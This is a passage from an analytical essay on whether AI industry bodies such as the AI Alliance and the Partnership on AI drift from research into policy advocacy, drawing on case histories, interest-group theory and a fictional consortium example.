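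*Anchors Aweigh?* (Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz, 2020) raises two objections that bear on AI bodies. First, Grimes and colleagues assume each organisation has a single, agreed mission, when many have several. If an organisation keeps its missions in separate units, the same action can look like drift to one audience and normal work to another. If it blends its missions into one, it is unclear what it would be drifting from. Second, earlier research treated drift as slow and unintended, often noticed only afterwards. If a planned change also counts, it is hard to tell drift from ordinary strategy.

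A definition of drift based on behaviour serves officials better than one based on perception, because they need to know about a consortium's lobbying even if nobody noticed it at the time. It also makes intention less important. A planned change of course several years after the founding misleads anyone who still relies on the original purpose as much as a gradual slide does.

### Three things that look like drift

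Some bodies take up advocacy because their founders always meant them to. Such a body may spend its first year on technical work while it recruits members, then start to oppose bills, which looks like drift from outside. The founders' earlier policy papers are good evidence of what they intended, since companies rarely invent a new position for a new organisation. But founders can also write a plan so vaguely that outsiders don't recognise it.

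Growth can also look like drift. Suppose a body spends $2 million a year, all on research, and five years later spends $6 million, of which $2 million goes to policy. Policy has risen from nothing to a third of the budget, but research spending has doubled. The body has moved up the advocacy scale without abandoning its purpose. The case for calling this drift would be stronger if its research began to avoid results that hurt its policy position, which would not be visible in a budget.

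A body's work can also become political because the world around it changes. For example, a team might publish yearly reports on whether freely downloadable models help people build weapons. If a legislature then proposes to restrict those models, the reports become political evidence. Something similar has happened with open-source AI. By July 2026, Defense One (2026) was describing the future of open models in the United States as a "political lightning rod". A body in that position has drifted only if it changes what it does, such as by telling legislators how to vote.

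### Four tests

No single kind of evidence separates these cases, so it helps to compare several.

| Test | What to compare | What would suggest drift | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding documents | Launch objectives and founders' earlier policy papers, against current work | Advocacy that nothing in the early documents foresaw | A broad purpose can cover almost anything |
| Spending | Money for research and for policy, year by year | Policy grows while research shrinks | Many bodies report both in one figure, and members' unpaid time is missing |
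| Staff and board | Who makes decisions, and for whom they work | Companies or policy staff take over seats that researchers or charities held | Job titles say little about what people do |
| Outputs over time | Reports, comments and statements, by date | Positions on bills displace technical work | The body chooses what to list |

A body's founding documents are the best evidence of whether it was designed to do policy advocacy or drifted into it. Its spending best shows whether it has drifted or simply grown, and a dated list of its outputs shows whether the body itself changed or only its surroundings did.

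### The AI Alliance's founding objectives

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with six objectives. Five were about technical work, training or events. The other was to develop educational material to "inform the public discourse and policymakers" about AI's benefits and risks and about "precision regulation".

Two directors of IBM's Policy Lab had already used that phrase for the company's own proposals in January 2020, in *IBM calls for precision regulation on AI* (Hagemann and Leclerc, 2020). In the essay, IBM (2023) argues that rules should depend on how risky each use of AI is and that whoever controls that use should be responsible for it. It asks companies to appoint an AI ethics official, assess risks, disclose when people are dealing with AI, explain its decisions and test for bias. It also says governments can encourage such testing through shared standards, without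 "new and potentially cumbersome" AI-specific requirements, and suggests some protection from liability for companies that follow the standards. The Alliance's founding objectives therefore included teaching policymakers about a regulatory approach that IBM, one of its two founders, had promoted for almost four years.

Other evidence from the launch supports this. Meta's spokesman in the announcement was Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs. The president of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, a founding member, said he expected the members to "advocate for policies that nurture a vibrant, open AI ecosystem". In *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* (Weiss, 2023), IBM executive Darío Gil complained that a very small number of institutions had dominated the discussion of AI. Asked which ones, he replied "You know who". Weiss presented the Alliance as an apparent challenge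 to OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and reported that its governance might lead to a separate non-profit.

In its announcement, the AI Alliance promised working groups, a governing board and a technical committee, but mentioned no plan to take positions on bills or raise money for lobbying. A university that joined to share models and train students could reasonably have expected a research consortium that also did some public education.

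### From comments to a campaign

The Alliance's first known policy work was at level 1. In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on communications policy, asked for views on models whose weights are widely available. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. The Alliance responded, and wrote in *Responding to the U.S. NTIA request for comment* that the comment period was important because it let interested parties influence the policy framework.

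Later that year the AI Alliance commented on NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, which the Frontier Model Forum also commented on in September 2024. Both asked NIST to use marginal risk, and the Alliance cited a Forum paper in support. Unlike the Forum, the Alliance also objected to an "excessive focus on potential risks", asked for more weight on benefits, and cited a forecast that AI could add $10 trillion to the world economy.

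NIST had recommended that developers be able to withdraw access to a model and monitor its use. The Alliance's strongest technical point was that developers of open models can do neither after release, because the copies run on other people's computers. It proposed that NIST give these tasks to whoever is best placed to do them, such as the company that builds a product on the model. It gave the example of one model that summarises both lunch menus and terrorist threats, where the risk comes from the use. This is a fair argument, but IBM had also argued in 2020 that responsibility should follow control over each use. The argument leaves open who would be responsible when an anonymous person downloads a model and misuses it.

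In May 2024, about five months after its launch, the Alliance reached level 2 by publicly criticising SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. While Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding whether to sign it, the Alliance published a second statement in favour of a veto. It argued that the bill would burden open-source development, limit start-ups' access to advanced models and make people more dependent on proprietary ones. Trade groups made similar economic arguments. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* called the bill a "disastrous step backwards" that would hamstring innovation. The Alliance used milder language and said it supported thoughtful regulation, but it also wanted the bill vetoed. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

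The Alliance also spoke for its members differently in the two kinds of document. In its NIST comment, it said the content did not necessarily represent any particular member. In the veto statement, it wrote as "We, members of the AI Alliance" but named no one, so readers could not tell who had agreed. Its launch partners had included NASA, the US National Science Foundation and many universities, none of which would normally campaign against a state bill.

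By about the end of 2024, the AI Alliance had a standing group for this work. Its *AI Policy Advocacy Working Group* describes a group that met every two weeks and listed the two agency comments and its opposition to SB 1047 as finished projects. Work in progress included a submission to Japan's competition authority, a survey for the Australian government and a statement on the CREATE AI Act, a US bill to make permanent a national store of computing power and data for researchers. The Alliance had been a partner in the store's pilot since its launch. A position on the bill would therefore have been level 2 advocacy in favour of public research, so moving up the scale does not always mean turning against research.

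### Two organisations from one

In June 2025 the Alliance split into a research charity and an advocacy association. Grimes and colleagues call this response to suspicions of drift "segregation". Their example is Disney, which released films for adults under the Touchstone name to protect its reputation for family films. A simpler explanation for the Alliance's split is that US tax law limits how much a charity may lobby. The split is good evidence that the Alliance's leaders expected to do enough advocacy to need a second legal body, but it doesn't show that they were worried about their image.

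According to the AI Alliance (2025), three of the laboratory's six directors were to come from companies (IBM, Meta and the data company BrightQuery) and three from non-profits or universities (the web archive Common Crawl, the benchmarking group MLCommons and ETH Zurich). The association's four founding directors all came from companies: IBM, Meta, Aitomatic and ServiceNow. Universities and non-profits therefore had a say in the research but no seat on the association's founding board, which decided the advocacy.

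The association exists partly for advocacy, even though its named directors were technology executives and a chief executive. Most directors of the Frontier Model Forum work in policy, yet the Forum has stayed at level 1. The purpose that founders give a board seems to matter more than its members' day jobs.

The Alliance also changed how it described itself. In 2023 it spoke of an open community that would help developers and researchers. In June 2025 it spoke of one that "develops, supports and advocates for" open research and technology. Grimes and colleagues use the term "abstracting" for when an organisation widens its stated identity to fit both old and new activities, as Apple did when it dropped "Computer" from its name. Anyone who compares a body's current work only with its current mission statement will miss such a change.

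The association's 2026 membership page contains the clearest move up the scale. The AI Alliance promises four programmes for 2026 and 2027:

- a public campaign through the press, expert voices and sign-on letters;
- explanatory publications;
- "targeted education" for Congress, the administration and federal agencies;
- a policy framework modelled on the "Framework for Global Electronic Commerce", a 1997 Clinton administration paper that favoured leaving the early internet largely to private companies.

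Dues pay for these programmes, an arrangement that is level 3 in design. The page also carries the usual business-league notice about dues spent on lobbying, which shows only that the association expects to be able to lobby. A lobbying registration or a tax return would be firmer evidence of how much it has done.

| Date | Step | Advocacy level |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Launch, with one objective on informing policymakers | 0, with policy education planned |
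| Early 2024 | Comment to the NTIA on open models | 1 |
| May 2024 | Public criticism of SB 1047 | 2 |
| Second half of 2024 | Comment to NIST on misuse of models | 1 |
| Before the SB 1047 veto | Statement in favour of a veto | 2 |
| June 2025 | Separate association for technology and advocacy | 2, with a structure that allows 3 |
| 2026 | Dues fund a campaign and the education of legislators | 3, as planned |

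### Design, growth or drift?

The AI Alliance has clearly moved up the advocacy scale, but it is harder to tell whether it has moved away from its founding purpose. From the start, it promoted an approach to regulation that IBM had written years earlier, and its later comments apply that approach. It was also founded to defend open development against companies that sell access to closed models, and any law that restricts open models directly threatens that aim. On this evidence, its move into advocacy was mostly by design rather than drift.

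Outside events explain some of the timing, because the Alliance did not choose when the NTIA asked about open models or when California's legislature took up SB 1047. But they cannot explain the whole change. Many organisations had technical views on SB 1047 and did not call for a veto, and the Alliance could have published only an analysis of the bill's effect on open models.

The Alliance has also grown, from more than 50 participants at launch to more than 180 in June 2025 and more than 200 in 2026. Its 2026 targets include over $100 million for open data, models and agents, and 10,000 contributors. Although these are only targets, they suggest that the Alliance is not giving up technical work. The association itself supports Project Tapestry, a consortium for building and training open models. In a July webinar, the AI Alliance said that the association would also allow it to raise money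 for such projects and fund non-profit work.

That arrangement makes the two bodies less separate than their legal forms suggest. Fundraising for policy can help pay for research, and companies that join for the research also support the policy work. This may leave the research better funded, but it could also make the laboratory reluctant to publish a finding that open models are more dangerous than the association tells Congress. Publishing such a finding would be strong evidence that the laboratory's research is independent. Because the two bodies keep separate accounts, outsiders should eventually be able to compare how fast each one's spending grows and see whether advocacy has drawn money away from research.

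The best argument for drift is that some members joined for research. The Alliance promised to "inform policymakers", but in its first year it went much further and campaigned for a veto. IBM probably saw the veto statement as part of the plan, while a university computer science department might reasonably have seen it as drift. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues would expect this disagreement in a body with separate missions.

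### The Partnership on AI's early policy work

The Partnership on AI was among the founding partners of the AI Alliance, but its history looks quite different. Large technology companies formed it in September 2016 as the Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society. The purpose in that name covers nearly any work on AI, including work on laws, so the founding-document test gives little help.

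VentureBeat (2020) reported that the Partnership began to engage with specific policy questions more than two years after its founding. It asked governments to create special visas for AI researchers, and it opposed the use of algorithms to judge whether defendants should be released before trial. These positions are close to level 2, although they concerned general policies more than particular bills. In October 2020 its executive director, Terah Lyons, said that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. It therefore took up policy at roughly the same time as it started its other programmes, and had no long period of pure research from which it could have drifted.

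The Partnership now has a formal policy programme. Its page *Public Policy* states that the Partnership is "a non-profit, not a trade group or advocacy organization". American trade associations are also non-profits, so that status settles little. The Partnership is right that it is not a trade group, because companies hold only half of its board seats and it is a 501(c)(3) charity. Its denial of advocacy is more doubtful. The same page says it helps to shape AI policy through work with the OECD, the United Nations, the White House science office and others. The denial holds if that work consists of explaining options. But when the Partnership asked for new visas, it was urging governments to change a policy, which is advocacy in the ordinary sense.

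The Partnership on AI's policy steering committee has 21 members. Three come from Apple, IBM and Microsoft, which helped found the Partnership. Others come from Hugging Face, JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard, and several represent civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy & Technology and the human rights group WITNESS. The committee is far more varied than the Frontier Model Forum's board and would probably struggle to agree on a campaign for or against a safety bill.

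The spending test fails for a simpler reason. The Partnership on AI (2025) reports 79% of its 2025 expenses under one heading that covers programmes, research and policy, with the rest going to administration (13%) and fundraising (8%). These figures don't show whether policy has grown while research has shrunk. Reporting the two separately would cost the Partnership almost nothing and would make its claim not to be an advocacy organisation much easier to check.

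The Partnership on AI got 53% of its income from companies and 47% from philanthropy. Because it depends heavily on both, it has some protection from its corporate funders. That protection is weaker if a few large firms supply most of the corporate money, because together they could threaten a large part of the budget.

The projects in the same report do not look like the work of a body turning into a lobby. Eight of the eleven cover subjects such as AI-generated media, workers and the fair collection of demographic data. The other three come under global policy, and one of them examines how well developers document the effects of their models after release. The Partnership continued that work with a 2026 report on 13 organisations, based on more than 150 documents. A progress report on developers' practices is uncomfortable for members such as Google and OpenAI, and a trade association would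 have little reason to write one.

The remaining policy item is the Partnership's contribution to the EU AI Act's code of practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their legal duties. The EU invited outside groups to help draft the code, so this contribution is at level 1. Judging by its outputs, the Partnership has stayed between levels 1 and 2 since it began its programmes, with no clear movement upwards.

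### Access Now's resignation

In October 2020 the digital rights organisation Access Now resigned from the Partnership after about a year as a member. It wrote in its resignation letter that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" there. Access Now had joined hoping to change how companies behave, but it did not find that the Partnership had changed its corporate members' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically.

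Access Now also disagreed with the Partnership about policy. It wanted governments to ban facial recognition and other biometric technology that allows mass surveillance, and it preferred fixed limits to approaches based on ethics or weighing risks. It concluded that members' views were too far apart for the Partnership to produce anything close to Access Now's position. This objection would have applied even if every company had behaved well, because it was about the limits of consensus.

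The disagreement over facial recognition was also commercial. Amazon and Microsoft, both Partnership members, were among the best-known sellers of the technology, according to VentureBeat. The American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also members, had supported bans. The Partnership published educational material on facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it.

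Lyons answered that changing industry practice takes time and that results would probably appear over the following year. As evidence of progress, she cited a contest for detecting faked videos, in which Facebook and Microsoft took part, and work on fairness and transparency that she said had influenced companies she declined to name. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most effect and would not always be best placed to take a stance.

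Her first point was reasonable for an organisation with two years of programme work. The contest is weak evidence, though, because detecting fakes does not require a company to give up a product. The influence she described would be much better evidence if outsiders could see which company had changed what. VentureBeat noted that the Partnership rarely revealed which members had contributed to its policy papers, so outsiders also could not check whether civil society had much influence on the papers.

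The Partnership's positions support Access Now more than the reply does. It opposed pretrial risk tools, which come mostly from specialist suppliers and public bodies, and supported visas that would help technology companies to hire. It stayed neutral on facial recognition, which two of its largest members sold. Three cases are too few to prove a rule. A body that works by consensus would also produce this pattern without any pressure from companies, since agreement is easiest where no member loses, though the result for people subject to facial recognition would be the same.

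A body can fail its civil-society members without becoming an advocate. Access Now wanted the Partnership to advocate more and to press its companies harder, which is nearly the opposite of objecting to drift. Access Now's resignation might still count as evidence of drift under Grimes and colleagues' definition, because a member saw a gap between what the Partnership seemed to stand for and what it did. It does not count under a definition based on behaviour, because the Partnership had not moved up the scale.

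Neutrality can still serve companies. A government considering a ban may consult a partnership of firms and rights groups and get an explanation of the technology but no recommendation. Companies remain free to sell the technology while the government decides. For an annual contribution, they also gain some credibility from belonging to the same group as their critics. The advocacy scale does not measure this kind of influence.

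Departures can also make later drift more likely. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues argue that a body with several missions needs members who care about each of them, since their disagreements keep one interest from taking over. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation were members in 2020, but none of them appears in the Partnership's 2025 list of partners. They may have dropped off the list for many reasons, and the American Civil Liberties Union and Article 19 remain, while the child-protection group Thorn has joined. But two of the missing groups had backed bans on facial recognition, and without them the Partnership has fewer members likely to object if its corporate partners ask for more.

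## Why research bodies take up advocacy

The AI Alliance publicly criticised a state bill about five months after the alliance launched, while the Frontier Model Forum has mostly kept to answering official requests. Research on business lobbying does not directly explain this difference. *Business Collective Action* (Buchanan, Christiansen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 99 empirical studies of cooperation between competing firms and found that scholars had usually studied each form of cooperation on its own. It also found little theory about when firms choose a trade association, a research consortium or some combination.

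The available explanations come mostly from older work on interest groups. A research body's advocacy could be a by-product of services its members value, or it could come from the need to satisfy both members and officials. The largest funders might want it, officials might ask for it, or a threat might make it risky to stay silent.

### Lobbying as a by-product

A favourable law benefits every firm in an industry, including firms that did nothing to get it. Economists call this a collective good. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that a large group will rarely lobby for a collective good just because its members would gain from it. Suppose a campaign costs $1 million and would save an industry $20 million a year. If the industry has 1,000 equal firms, each would save $20,000, and no firm's contribution would decide the outcome. Each firm does best by letting the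 others pay, so the campaign never happens. But if one firm makes up 40% of the industry, it would save $8 million and would be willing to pay for the whole campaign itself.

Some large groups lobby anyway, and Olson noticed that they had all organised for another purpose as well. They attract members with selective incentives, which are benefits or penalties that an organisation can apply to some people and not others. In the mid-twentieth century, the American Medical Association helped its members defend themselves against malpractice suits and published a journal that 89% of doctors in a Michigan survey received. The dues doctors paid for these services also supported a powerful lobby. University teachers had no comparable lobby, and Olson thought this was mainly because they got their journals and conferences from separate learned societies.

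A research consortium can work the same way. Members join for shared tests, data and meetings, and once they are paying dues, the consortium can add a policy officer at little extra cost. On this explanation, advocacy should begin after a body has built services its members would miss. Olson also thought members would put up with a good deal of politics they disliked to keep such services. For example, a university might stay in the AI Alliance for its open models even if it objected to the Alliance's position on a bill.

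Olson applied the by-product theory only to large groups, however. He thought an industry with a handful of firms could lobby directly, since each firm's share of the gain would be large enough to justify paying. The theory therefore suits the AI Alliance, which has more than 200 members, better than the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members could form a lobby without doing any research together.

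Evidence on Olson's claim about small groups is mixed. Drope and Hansen (2009), in *New Evidence for the Theory of Groups*, used lobbying data from 1999 and 2000 and found that concentrated industries, where a few firms dominate, were more likely to have politically active associations. *Lobbying and the collective action problem* (2014) compared firms across countries and found no effect of concentration on lobbying across many statistical models. Both results could be right, since the first concerns associations and the second concerns individual firms. But Hansen, Mitchell and Drope, in *The Logic of Private and Collective Action*, consider the support for Olson poor in business politics, where his argument should work best, and *Political Representation in Concentrated Industries* describes the results as mixed at best.

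A more serious problem for research bodies is that the by-product theory explains how an organisation can afford to lobby but not why it starts. In *Who Governs the Business Association?*, Egerod, Libgober and Thieme (2026) searched federal lobbying records from 1998 to 2019 for 1,695 US business associations and found only 733. Most associations offer their members some kind of service, so many of the others presumably could have lobbied but did not.

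### Members on one side, officials on the other

An industry association stands between firms and officials who could deal with each other directly. Schmitter and Streeck (1981), in *The Organization of Business Interests*, argue that it survives only by offering both sides something better than direct contact. Members want services and representation. Officials want reliable information and an organisation that can get its members to keep an agreement, and they can offer recognition, concessions or subsidies in return. Schmitter and Streeck call these two sets of demands the "logic of membership" and the "logic of influence".

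The demands conflict because members want the association to press their case in full, while officials want a partner that compromises. Egerod and colleagues describe an example from 1962, when President Kennedy asked Congress for broad powers to cut tariffs. The board of the US Chamber of Commerce passed an emergency resolution that let its representatives support most of the bill. Under the Chamber's rules, the resolution lasted only until the next annual meeting, where members had to approve it. The leaders had therefore publicly committed to supporting the bill before they knew whether their members would agree.

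Schmitter and Streeck hypothesize that a voluntary association must, to some degree, involve its members, provide services to them, represent them and exercise some control over them. An association that only provides services becomes much like a firm, and one that only presses demands on government becomes much like a social movement. If they are right, a consortium that only does research is unlikely to stay that way. It will start to represent its members when they ask what else their dues pay for, or when officials begin to treat it as the industry's representative. Its advocacy would usually be a form of bargaining, in which it offers its members' cooperation and asks for an official role.

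The same theory allows for movement in the opposite direction. Schmitter and Streeck thought an association might start selling services to attract members and then find that services had become its main activity. An association's founding purpose was therefore a poor guide to what it had become.

*Interest Associations and Economic Growth* (Unger and Van Waarden, 1999) reports that the research project Schmitter and Streeck designed collected data on 352 associations in nine countries. The United States was not among the nine, and the project was not meant to cover bodies like the Frontier Model Forum. Schmitter and Streeck deliberately excluded academies and institutes that advance scientific or technical knowledge, even when businesses pay for them. Applying their theory to a research consortium therefore assumes that the consortium is already turning into an ordinary business association,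 which is what needs explaining.

The theory is also hard to disprove, because it can attribute an aggressive campaign to the pull of members and a cautious letter to the pull of officials. Testing it requires evidence of changes over time. A body that starts to lose members should become more combative, and one that gains official recognition should become more careful. A further complication is that losing favour with officials may lead a body to lose members, as seems to have happened when Microsoft and Amazon left the Coalition for Health AI after officials attacked it.

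### The largest payers set the agenda

Those who supply what an organisation needs to survive have power over it. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik developed this idea into resource dependence theory in the 1970s. An industry body needs money, experts' time and well-known members. If a few firms supply most of these, the theory predicts that the body will take up advocacy when those firms want it to, on the subjects that matter to them.

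In *One Voice, But Whose Voice?*, an article in *Business & Society*, the management scholar Michael Barnett compared the spending of 148 major trade associations over time with profits in their industries. Associations spent more when the profits of the four largest firms fell, but their spending was unrelated to the profits of the industry as a whole. Barnett inferred that large firms control associations' agendas and may use them for their own ends. However, total spending does not show what an association lobbied for, and large firms in difficulty might also pay for extra work that smaller members welcome.

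Egerod and colleagues found that about 87% of associations with available data charged some members more than others, and the highest dues were typically almost four times the lowest. Listed companies with a seat on an association's board had more than eight times the assets of other companies in their industry. When a company that lobbied joined a board, the association became more likely to lobby too, mainly if the company was large and the board changed slowly. Unequal dues made no clear difference in the main analysis, but they seemed to increase large firms' influence when the researchers matched associations to lobbying records in another way. The evidence is therefore stronger for influence through long-held board seats than through dues.

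Egerod and colleagues obtained the governing documents of 112 associations and found that about three-quarters gave voting members equal votes. Only 10% tied votes to a member's size or payments. The sample is not representative, but it shows that a body can have democratic bylaws and still depend on a few firms for its income. Bylaws alone do not show whether collective action is what Buchanan and colleagues call "representative", serving all the participating firms, or "controlled", shaped by a few firms or a governing organisation.

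In December 2017 the board of the Financial Services Roundtable, a US lobby for financial companies, limited membership to two payment networks and banks with at least $25 billion in assets. This forced out 37 firms, including State Farm, whose chief executive was due to become the Roundtable's next chairman. The Roundtable soon merged into a new group, the Bank Policy Institute, which relied more on detailed research and less on campaign donations. The largest members wanted more research because they thought it was a better way to deal with legislators, so a growing research budget doesn't prove that a body is moving away from politics.

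Resource dependence theory can also predict that a research body will stay out of advocacy. Large companies with their own lobbyists, such as the Frontier Model Forum's members, may prefer an industry body that avoids politics. The theory only gives a clear prediction when outsiders know what the largest funders want from the body, and those funders rarely publish that.

### Officials who ask for help

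An agency short of expertise finds it easier to consult one body than dozens of companies. A research body asked for advice has to form an opinion. It may hire someone to write the reply, and that person gets to know the officials, which makes the next request easier. This is the "subsidy" that Hall and Deardorff described, initiated here by the officials. If this explanation is right, advocacy should begin with an invitation, stay close to the officials' questions and be mostly technical.

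Governments have sometimes helped create the organisations that later lobbied them. Olson traced the American Farm Bureau Federation to a scheme for spreading agricultural research. From 1914 the federal government and the states shared the cost of county agents, who taught farmers better methods. Many states paid for an agent only if the county's farmers formed an association, which became known as a farm bureau. In 1919 the bureaus formed the national federation, which became one of the most powerful American farm lobbies. *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (Walker, 1983) found that outside patrons, including government agencies, had helped many American groups start and survive.

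Officials can also draw an existing body further into politics. After the Chamber of Commerce backed Kennedy's trade bill, it exchanged political intelligence with the White House and supplied reports addressing the concerns of particular members of Congress. Its foreign commerce department worked on nothing else in 1962. Federal health officials have had a close and changing relationship with the Coalition for Health AI.

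Government demand for advice cannot easily explain why a research body would campaign against something officials are trying to do. It also explains little about the content of the advice, since two bodies that receive the same request may recommend opposite things. Invitations are not always independent evidence of demand. A consortium's staff might persuade an agency to hold a public consultation on a subject and then respond as invited experts. The public docket would show the invitation but not the earlier conversation.

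### A threat that makes silence costly

The political scientist David Truman argued in 1951 that interest groups form in response to disturbances. In Walker's summary, an economic or political change disrupts people's lives, they realize they share an interest, and they may then form an association. For a research consortium, the disturbance might be a bill that restricts its members' products or a rival coalition that gives legislators the opposite advice. If this explanation is right, advocacy should begin soon after the threat appears, concentrate on it and fade when it passes.

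Some of the history fits this explanation. Buchanan and colleagues describe how American companies began to organise across industries in the 1970s, when business leaders felt they had lost power to the social movements of the 1960s. The AI Alliance's opposition to SB 1047 also fits.

Olson thought Truman had shown why people might need an association but not how they formed one. If hardship were enough, associations should have multiplied during the industrial revolution, but Truman reported that they had formed fastest in the years before he wrote, which were mostly prosperous. Olson also pointed out that American trade unions grew before and during the two world wars but not in the worst years of the Depression, from 1929 to 1933.

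This objection is weaker for a research consortium, which already has members, dues and staff, so a threat only has to give it a new task. The greater difficulty is that few threats affect all members equally. A law against releasing powerful open models would hurt companies that give their models away and might help companies that sell access to closed ones. A consortium that included both could easily end up taking no position.

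### Associations that do little lobbying

Much of what associations do is not political. In 1983 the organisation scholars Udo Staber and Howard Aldrich sorted associations' work into four areas, which *Trade associations* lists as commercial, public, political and solidaristic. Commercial work might include trade statistics or help collecting debts, while solidaristic work builds fellowship among members. A research consortium's shared tests would be mainly commercial in this scheme, so a move into advocacy adds a political function to a body that may already have several others.

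Aldrich, Staber and two colleagues later studied how US trade associations disbanded between 1900 and 1983. They treated these associations as "minimalist" organisations, which cost little to found and maintain. Such an association can continue for years with a small office and a few services, and it may never need a political success to justify its existence. This weakens the idea that every industry body must eventually lobby to survive.

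In *Solidarity in Strategy* (2012), the sociologist Lyn Spillman argued that American trade associations mainly give people in an industry a shared identity and a common way of talking about their work, and that scholars had paid too much attention to their lobbying. *Meta-Organization Matters* (Spillman, 2018) calls for research over time on the conditions under which particular association activities become consequential. No such study yet exists for AI bodies, which are only a few years old. Spillman's account also suggests that an association that does no advocacy might unintentionally make it easier to start, because members who think of themselves as one industry will more easily agree on a political message.

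Spending data support the view that lobbying is unusual. In Egerod and colleagues' sample, the median association reported no federal lobbying expenses, and lobbying averaged about 1% of associations' budgets. These figures exclude state lobbying and policy work that needs no registration, so many associations that reported no spending may still be at level 1 or 2 of the advocacy scale. But the figures do show that associations do not normally progress to paid lobbying, which is level 3.

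The people who run an association also change. More than half of the associations that Egerod and colleagues examined had no four-year period in which half the board stayed in place. Chief executives lasted longer, with 72% of associations keeping the same one for at least one four-year period. The directors who agreed on a consortium's founding purpose may therefore have left by the time someone proposes lobbying, while the executive who would run the new programme may still be there. None of the five explanations covers these paid managers in much detail, though they may have their own reasons to want a larger organisation.

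Aldrich argues in *Will Trade Associations Exacerbate Growing Economic Inequality in the United States?* that American business leaders have become less united over several decades, which has increased the relative power of trade associations. If he is right, AI companies have more reason than earlier industries did to seek influence through their own bodies, since business leaders as a group are less likely to speak for them.

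### A ten-firm consortium faces a testing bill

A fictional case shows where the explanations differ. Ten AI companies run a consortium that designs safety tests, with a budget of $5 million a year. Two large firms, A and B, pay $1.5 million each, and the other eight pay $250,000 each. Each firm has one vote. A state legislator then introduces a bill that would require all AI developers to pass the consortium's tests before releasing a model.

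A and B release models often, and the wait for results would cost each of them $3 million a year. The eight smaller firms would each gain $500,000 a year, because an official pass would reassure customers who might otherwise buy from A or B. A lobbying campaign for or against the bill would cost $1 million.

**By-product.** A and B can each afford to fight the bill alone, since each has $3 million at stake and a campaign costs $1 million. None of the smaller firms would pay for a campaign alone, although together they would gain $4 million. The consortium campaigns for the bill on their behalf because it already collects their dues and they hold eight of its ten votes, while A and B lobby against the bill separately. With only eight firms, they might have shared the cost without the consortium, but the consortium makes it easier.

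To reach a bargain acceptable to both sides, the consortium's leaders offer to accept compulsory testing if the law guarantees results within 30 days and lets the consortium update the tests. A and B get shorter delays, the smaller firms get their official pass, and the legislator gets an industry that will comply. The consortium gets a guaranteed market for its tests, which its staff may value more than any of the members do.

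If the largest payers decide the consortium's position, it will oppose the bill or say nothing, whatever the other eight members want, because A and B could withdraw $3 million of its $5 million budget. The by-product explanation predicts the opposite. Which explanation is right depends on whether A and B can credibly threaten to leave. If they could build equally good tests for $1 million each, they could leave and save money. If it would cost them $4 million each, the smaller firms can ignore the threat. The bill would also make leaving less attractive, because once it became law, A and B would have to pass the consortium's tests even after resigning and would no longer have a vote on what the tests contained.

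Government demand can draw a research consortium into policy work. When a legislator's committee staff ask how its safety tests work and how often they wrongly fail safe models, the consortium answers and may supply definitions for a bill. It takes no side on the bill and does nothing unless asked.

A threat to its work can draw a research body into advocacy. The bill divides the consortium's members, so the consortium stays out of the debate at first. Then a rival group persuades another legislator to propose an amendment that would replace the consortium's tests with the rival's. All ten members would have to learn an unfamiliar system, and their investment in the old tests would lose most of its value, so the consortium campaigns against the amendment without waiting for an invitation.

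| Explanation | What the consortium does | Who moves first | What happens if the bill dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-product | Campaigns for the bill | Members who cannot afford their own lobbyists | It keeps its policy staff and finds other bills |
| Members and officials | Bargains for amendments and an official role | The consortium's leaders | It keeps up its contacts with officials |
| Largest payers | Opposes the bill or stays silent | A and B | It works on whatever A and B want next |
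| Government demand | Explains the tests and helps with drafting | Committee staff | It stops until officials ask again |
| Threat | Fights the rival's amendment | The whole board | It goes back to testing |

The consortium's public statements would not be enough to choose between these explanations. A neutral letter about test accuracy could mean that officials had asked for information, or that A and B had blocked anything stronger. Board minutes or a record of who first raised the bill would help, but neither is usually public.

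What happens after the bill dies is easier to observe. If government demand or a threat prompted the advocacy, it should stop or shrink once the occasion passes, and it would not count as drift, which has to be lasting. Under the by-product explanation, it should continue because the consortium now has policy staff and members used to paying for them. A threat can also start the advocacy and the by-product mechanism then keep it going.

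The AI Alliance may be an example of this sequence. It still had a standing policy group with projects abroad after the veto of SB 1047, which would be unexpected if it had only been responding to a temporary threat in California. The Frontier Model Forum's record fits both government demand and the preferences of large members that have their own lobbyists. One way to distinguish these explanations would be to see whether the Forum spoke against a bill that all its members opposed when no official had asked for its view. If it did, its earlier restraint would look more like its members' choice than a fixed limit on its role.

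## What happened to earlier industry research bodies

The Partnership on AI is ten years old and the other AI bodies are younger, so nobody can yet know what they will become. Cigarette makers, food companies, vehicle manufacturers and chip makers set up joint research bodies earlier, between 1954 and 1987. A federal judge found that the tobacco body had been part of a fraud. The food body lost several of its best-known members. The vehicle body confirmed air-pollution findings that its corporate funders had reason to dislike. The chip makers' bodies kept mostly to engineering.

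### Tobacco: a research committee and a separate lobby

By the early 1950s, experiments on mice and studies of patients were linking cigarettes to lung cancer. In December 1953 the heads of the largest US tobacco companies met Hill & Knowlton, a public relations firm, at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Hill & Knowlton ran it from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building, according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*.

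The Tobacco Industry Research Committee introduced itself on 4 January 1954 with *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. According to *TIRC Announced*, a document in an archive of industry papers, 14 tobacco companies and trade associations sponsored the advertisement, which was aimed at an estimated 43 million Americans. The sponsors promised to pay for research into tobacco and health, to put a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" in charge, and to set up an advisory board of scientists with no stake in the industry.

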